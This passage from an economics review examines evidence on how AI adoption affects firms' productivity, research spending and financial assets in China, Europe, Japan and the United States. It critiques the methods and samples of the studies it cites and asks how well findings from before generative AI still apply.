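The clearest difference is in the short-term assets of state-owned firms. Guo and colleagues attribute it to government support and stricter rules on liquidity. These assets are probably mostly cash, so the finding has little to do with strategic holdings. They attribute the result for eastern firms' long-term assets to the region's venture capital networks, which help companies find projects to invest in. That would be a strategic reason, but the measure also includes buildings that firms let to tenants, and the estimates do not separate these from investments in projects.

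The sizes of all these effects are doubtful. The short-term estimates by region and by size are all larger than the whole-sample estimate, as are the long-term ones. The two regional groups also have 21,909 observations in total, 750 more than the main comparison, so the regressions did not use the same sample.

### Why Chinese results may not travel

Rech and colleagues write that policy incentives shaped AI adoption among Chinese firms as much as the expected return did, with large differences between provinces. They warn that government pressure can lead to symbolic adoption, where firms relabel what they already do.

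Subsidies can lead firms to adopt AI that would otherwise lose them money. A firm would not buy an AI system that costs 10 million yuan and earns 8 million, but with a subsidy of 4 million it would gain 2 million. A study of subsidised firms includes many such projects, so it may understate what AI does for a company that adopts it for commercial reasons. But it may overstate AI's effect on research if the province that subsidises AI also pays for research. Nobody knows which error is larger.

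Annual reports are also harder to compare between countries than accounts are. Rech and colleagues suggest that Chinese officials may favour firms that use AI. If they do, managers in China have a reason to mention AI that managers elsewhere lack, so the same number of AI words in a Chinese and an American report need not indicate the same amount of AI use.

The findings on financial assets are probably the least likely to apply elsewhere. They come from a period when Chinese regulators were restricting popular investment products and some manufacturers were borrowing cheaply to lend at higher rates. A German or Japanese manufacturer adopting AI would start from different conditions.

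### Europe and its unlisted firms

European surveys include many companies that have never sold shares to the public. Aldasoro and colleagues use a European Investment Bank survey of investment by more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the European Union and the United States, matched to company accounts. To isolate the effect of AI, they predict each European firm's adoption from the adoption rate of similar American firms, on the assumption that the American firms' decisions don't depend on the European firm's own prospects. This method does not remove every common cause. For example, a worldwide boom in medical devices could lead American makers to adopt AI and European ones to invest more.

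In Europe, the average gain of 4% in output per worker is concentrated in medium and large firms. The pattern is similar in the United States, although the gain there was in sales, not productivity. European AI adopters are also more innovative and pay higher wages.

*The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (Ropele and Tagliabracci, 2026) combines company accounts with a Bank of Italy survey of firms with at least 50 employees, carried out in the third quarter of 2024. Using a difference-in-differences comparison, it finds that AI raised productivity and profitability. White-collar employment rose and blue-collar employment fell, with no detectable change in total employment. None of the paper's main findings concerns research budgets or financial assets.

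In that survey, 11% of firms used AI. In December 2025, the European Central Bank's survey put the figure for Italy at 52%. AI spread quickly between the two surveys, but their definitions also differed. The Italian survey counted firms where AI was important and already in use, while the European one also counted occasional use and pilot projects, so a firm with only a pilot project could count as an adopter in the European survey but not in the Italian one.

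Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues analyse the European survey in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*. The survey covers about 5,000 non-financial firms in 12 countries. About 70% of firms used AI in some way, but only 7% used it significantly. Large firms were more likely to use AI (87%) than firms with fewer than ten employees (about 60%), but only 7% to 8% of firms in each size group used it significantly.

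The survey also asked what share of total investment firms expected to put into AI over the next 12 months.

| Current use of AI | Expected AI share of investment |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Moderate | 11% |
| Significant | 20% |
| All firms | 9% |

Among significant users, smaller firms planned a slightly larger share than large ones (21% compared with 17%). Because these figures are shares, they come closer to measuring a shift than most of the American evidence. However, they are plans, and AI investment is not the same as innovation investment, since a firm may buy a system to process invoices. Most users said they adopted AI to improve their business processes, and fewer cited supporting research.

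The shares also don't show whether other investment falls. If a firm raises its investment from 100 to 125 and puts the extra 25 into AI, AI's share is 20% but other investment is still 100. This is plausible, because significant users were 9 percentage points more likely than non-users to expect their fixed investment to rise over the next three months.

Ferrando and colleagues also describe a randomised trial that Baumann and colleagues ran within the survey. About 80% of firms underestimated how many similar companies had invested in AI. Half of the firms were told the true figure, and they then planned to put nearly 2 percentage points more of their investment into AI than the other half did. This is strong evidence that news about competitors changes AI plans. Researchers could later match the firms to their accounts and compare the two groups' research spending and financial assets.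 But the news might prompt a firm to raise its research budget even if it bought no AI.

Funding is also linked to AI adoption in Europe. Firms that used internal funds were 8.7 percentage points more likely to use AI than comparable firms that did not. The difference was 7.2 points for subsidised bank loans and 5.4 points for ordinary ones. Among large firms, only internal funds showed a significant link. These results roughly parallel the American finding that firms with more cash went on to hire more AI workers. The European firms were mostly unlisted, and generative AI was widely available at the time.

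French evidence suggests that results also depend on whether a firm builds or buys its AI. Ferrando and colleagues cite work by Calvino and Fontanelli in which French firms were more productive only if they developed AI themselves. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a survey of research on AI in organisations, lists another French study, based on 2019 data, in which AI use made productivity growth more volatile, mainly at firms that bought it. In the United States, by contrast, firms with more AI workers had steadier sales and cash flows. Firms that employ AI specialists probably build more of their own systems, so both findings can be right. A firm with less predictable results needs a larger cash reserve, so the French finding would imply a greater need for cash and the US finding a smaller one.

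Babina and colleagues also use US census figures that include unlisted firms. In these figures, industries that invested more in AI still grew faster from 2012 to 2017, but by less than in the data on listed firms alone. The market share of the four largest firms in these industries rose. Both results suggest that large listed companies gained the most. However, *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* cites McElheran and colleagues (2025), who also used US census data and found that productivity fell by 2% after firms adopted AI.

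### Japan

Inui, Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Evidence on Firm Productivity, Organizational Restructuring, and Reallocation in Japan*, match a government survey of companies to patent records. They treat firms that apply for AI patents as AI developers and find that these firms tend to be more productive. Highly skilled workers also make up a growing share of their workforce, without a significant fall in total employment.

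Inui and colleagues find that the number of subsidiaries tends to fall at firms that develop AI. A subsidiary is a company that another company controls, usually through a majority stake, so this is a decline in one kind of lasting, strategic equity stake. One would expect the opposite if AI led firms to collect stakes in other companies.

However, the result covers only the number of stakes a firm holds, not their value. A firm that merges three small subsidiaries into its own operations has fewer stakes but controls the same assets, and a firm that sells ten small subsidiaries and buys one large one may have more money in stakes than before. The count also leaves out minority stakes, such as a 10% holding in a start-up. Because the study identifies AI companies by their patents, it describes companies that invent AI, which may differ from those that only use it.

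*Productivity Dynamics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, another Japanese study, reports that 34% of workers in the machinery industry used AI at the end of 2025, and that research and development accounted for the largest share of the jobs in which they used it. On average, users applied AI to 12% of their tasks and became about 4% more productive. This supports the idea that AI helps with innovation in manufacturing, but the study does not measure how much employers spend on research.

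Generative AI has reached small Japanese firms more evenly than earlier digital services did. *How Has Generative AI Spread among Companies*, from Japan's Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI), reports that adoption was about the same at firms with one to five employees as at those with six to 20, and only a few percentage points higher at medium-sized firms. The gap is wider when the comparison includes the largest companies. In a March 2026 survey reported in Kyodo News' *Over 60% of Japanese firms with more than 1,000 workers use generative* (2026), 63.6% of firms with more than 1,000 employees used generative AI, compared with 29.6% of those with five or fewer.

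Konishi and Kubo (2026), in *Early Adoption of Generative AI among SMEs*, measure adoption using payments for generative AI services in the accounting records of about 87,000 small and medium-sized Japanese firms from 2022 to 2025. Payments are better evidence of use than what firms say in annual reports, though they miss the use of free tools. Accounting records also include a firm's other spending, so such data could show what small firms buy more or less of once they start paying for AI.

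### Technological readiness

A country's infrastructure and skills may affect how much its firms gain from AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Capability on Market Value* tests this with about 29,000 annual observations of firms in 28 countries from 2017 to 2021. It measures each country's AI capability with an index from Stanford University, and each firm's value with Tobin's q. Firms in countries with more AI capability had higher values, and the link was stronger in countries better prepared for new technology.

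The cross-country evidence is weaker than the number of observations suggests, because every firm in a country has the same AI score in a given year. With 28 countries and five years, there are at most 140 different scores. The link between AI scores and firm value is stronger in countries that are richer, have better digital networks or protect investors better, but these advantages tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. The main limitation is that the study measures what investors will pay for a firm, which doesn't show whether the firm spends its money on research, equipment or stakes in other companies.

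Readiness can also differ within a country. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* scores each technology field's readiness by how often the field appears with others in AI patents, then averages the scores over the fields in which a firm has patents. By a measure like this, two Chinese manufacturers in the same city can have very different prospects, a difference that national averages would miss.

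### Before and after generative AI

Most of the evidence on how firms use their money comes from before generative AI was widely available.

| Study | Country | Years | Firms | Generative AI in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babina and colleagues | United States | 2010–2018 | Listed, outside technology | No |
| Acharya and colleagues | United States | 2011–2021 | Listed, with patents | Hardly |
| Feng | China | 2011–2021 | Listed manufacturers | Hardly |
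| Guo and colleagues | China | 2010–2022 | Listed | Hardly |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | European Union | 2019–2024 | Listed and unlisted | In the last two years |
| Yu and colleagues | United States | 2016–2025 | Large, listed | In the last three years |
| Ropele and Tagliabracci | Italy | AI survey in 2024 | At least 50 employees | Yes |
| Ferrando and colleagues | 12 euro area countries | 2025 | Mostly unlisted | Yes |

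The older results probably apply best to firms that still build their own AI. A drug company that trains a model on its own laboratory data needs specialists, data and several years of work, much as it did in 2015. If AI led such firms to develop more products then, it probably still does.

The results apply less well to a firm that subscribes to a chatbot. The firm pays a small monthly fee and can cancel at any time. It has no large project to save for, so the cash it held beforehand should matter less, and the fee is unlikely to crowd out research. The subscription may also give the firm less of an advantage, because competitors can buy the same one.

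The effect of firm size is the result most likely to have changed. Small firms once lacked the data to train useful models, but generative models come already trained on other people's data. European firms of different sizes have similar rates of significant use, which fits this explanation but does not show that AI now helps small firms grow as much as large ones. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the comparison by thirds for the years since 2022, using a measure that also counts the AI that firms rent.
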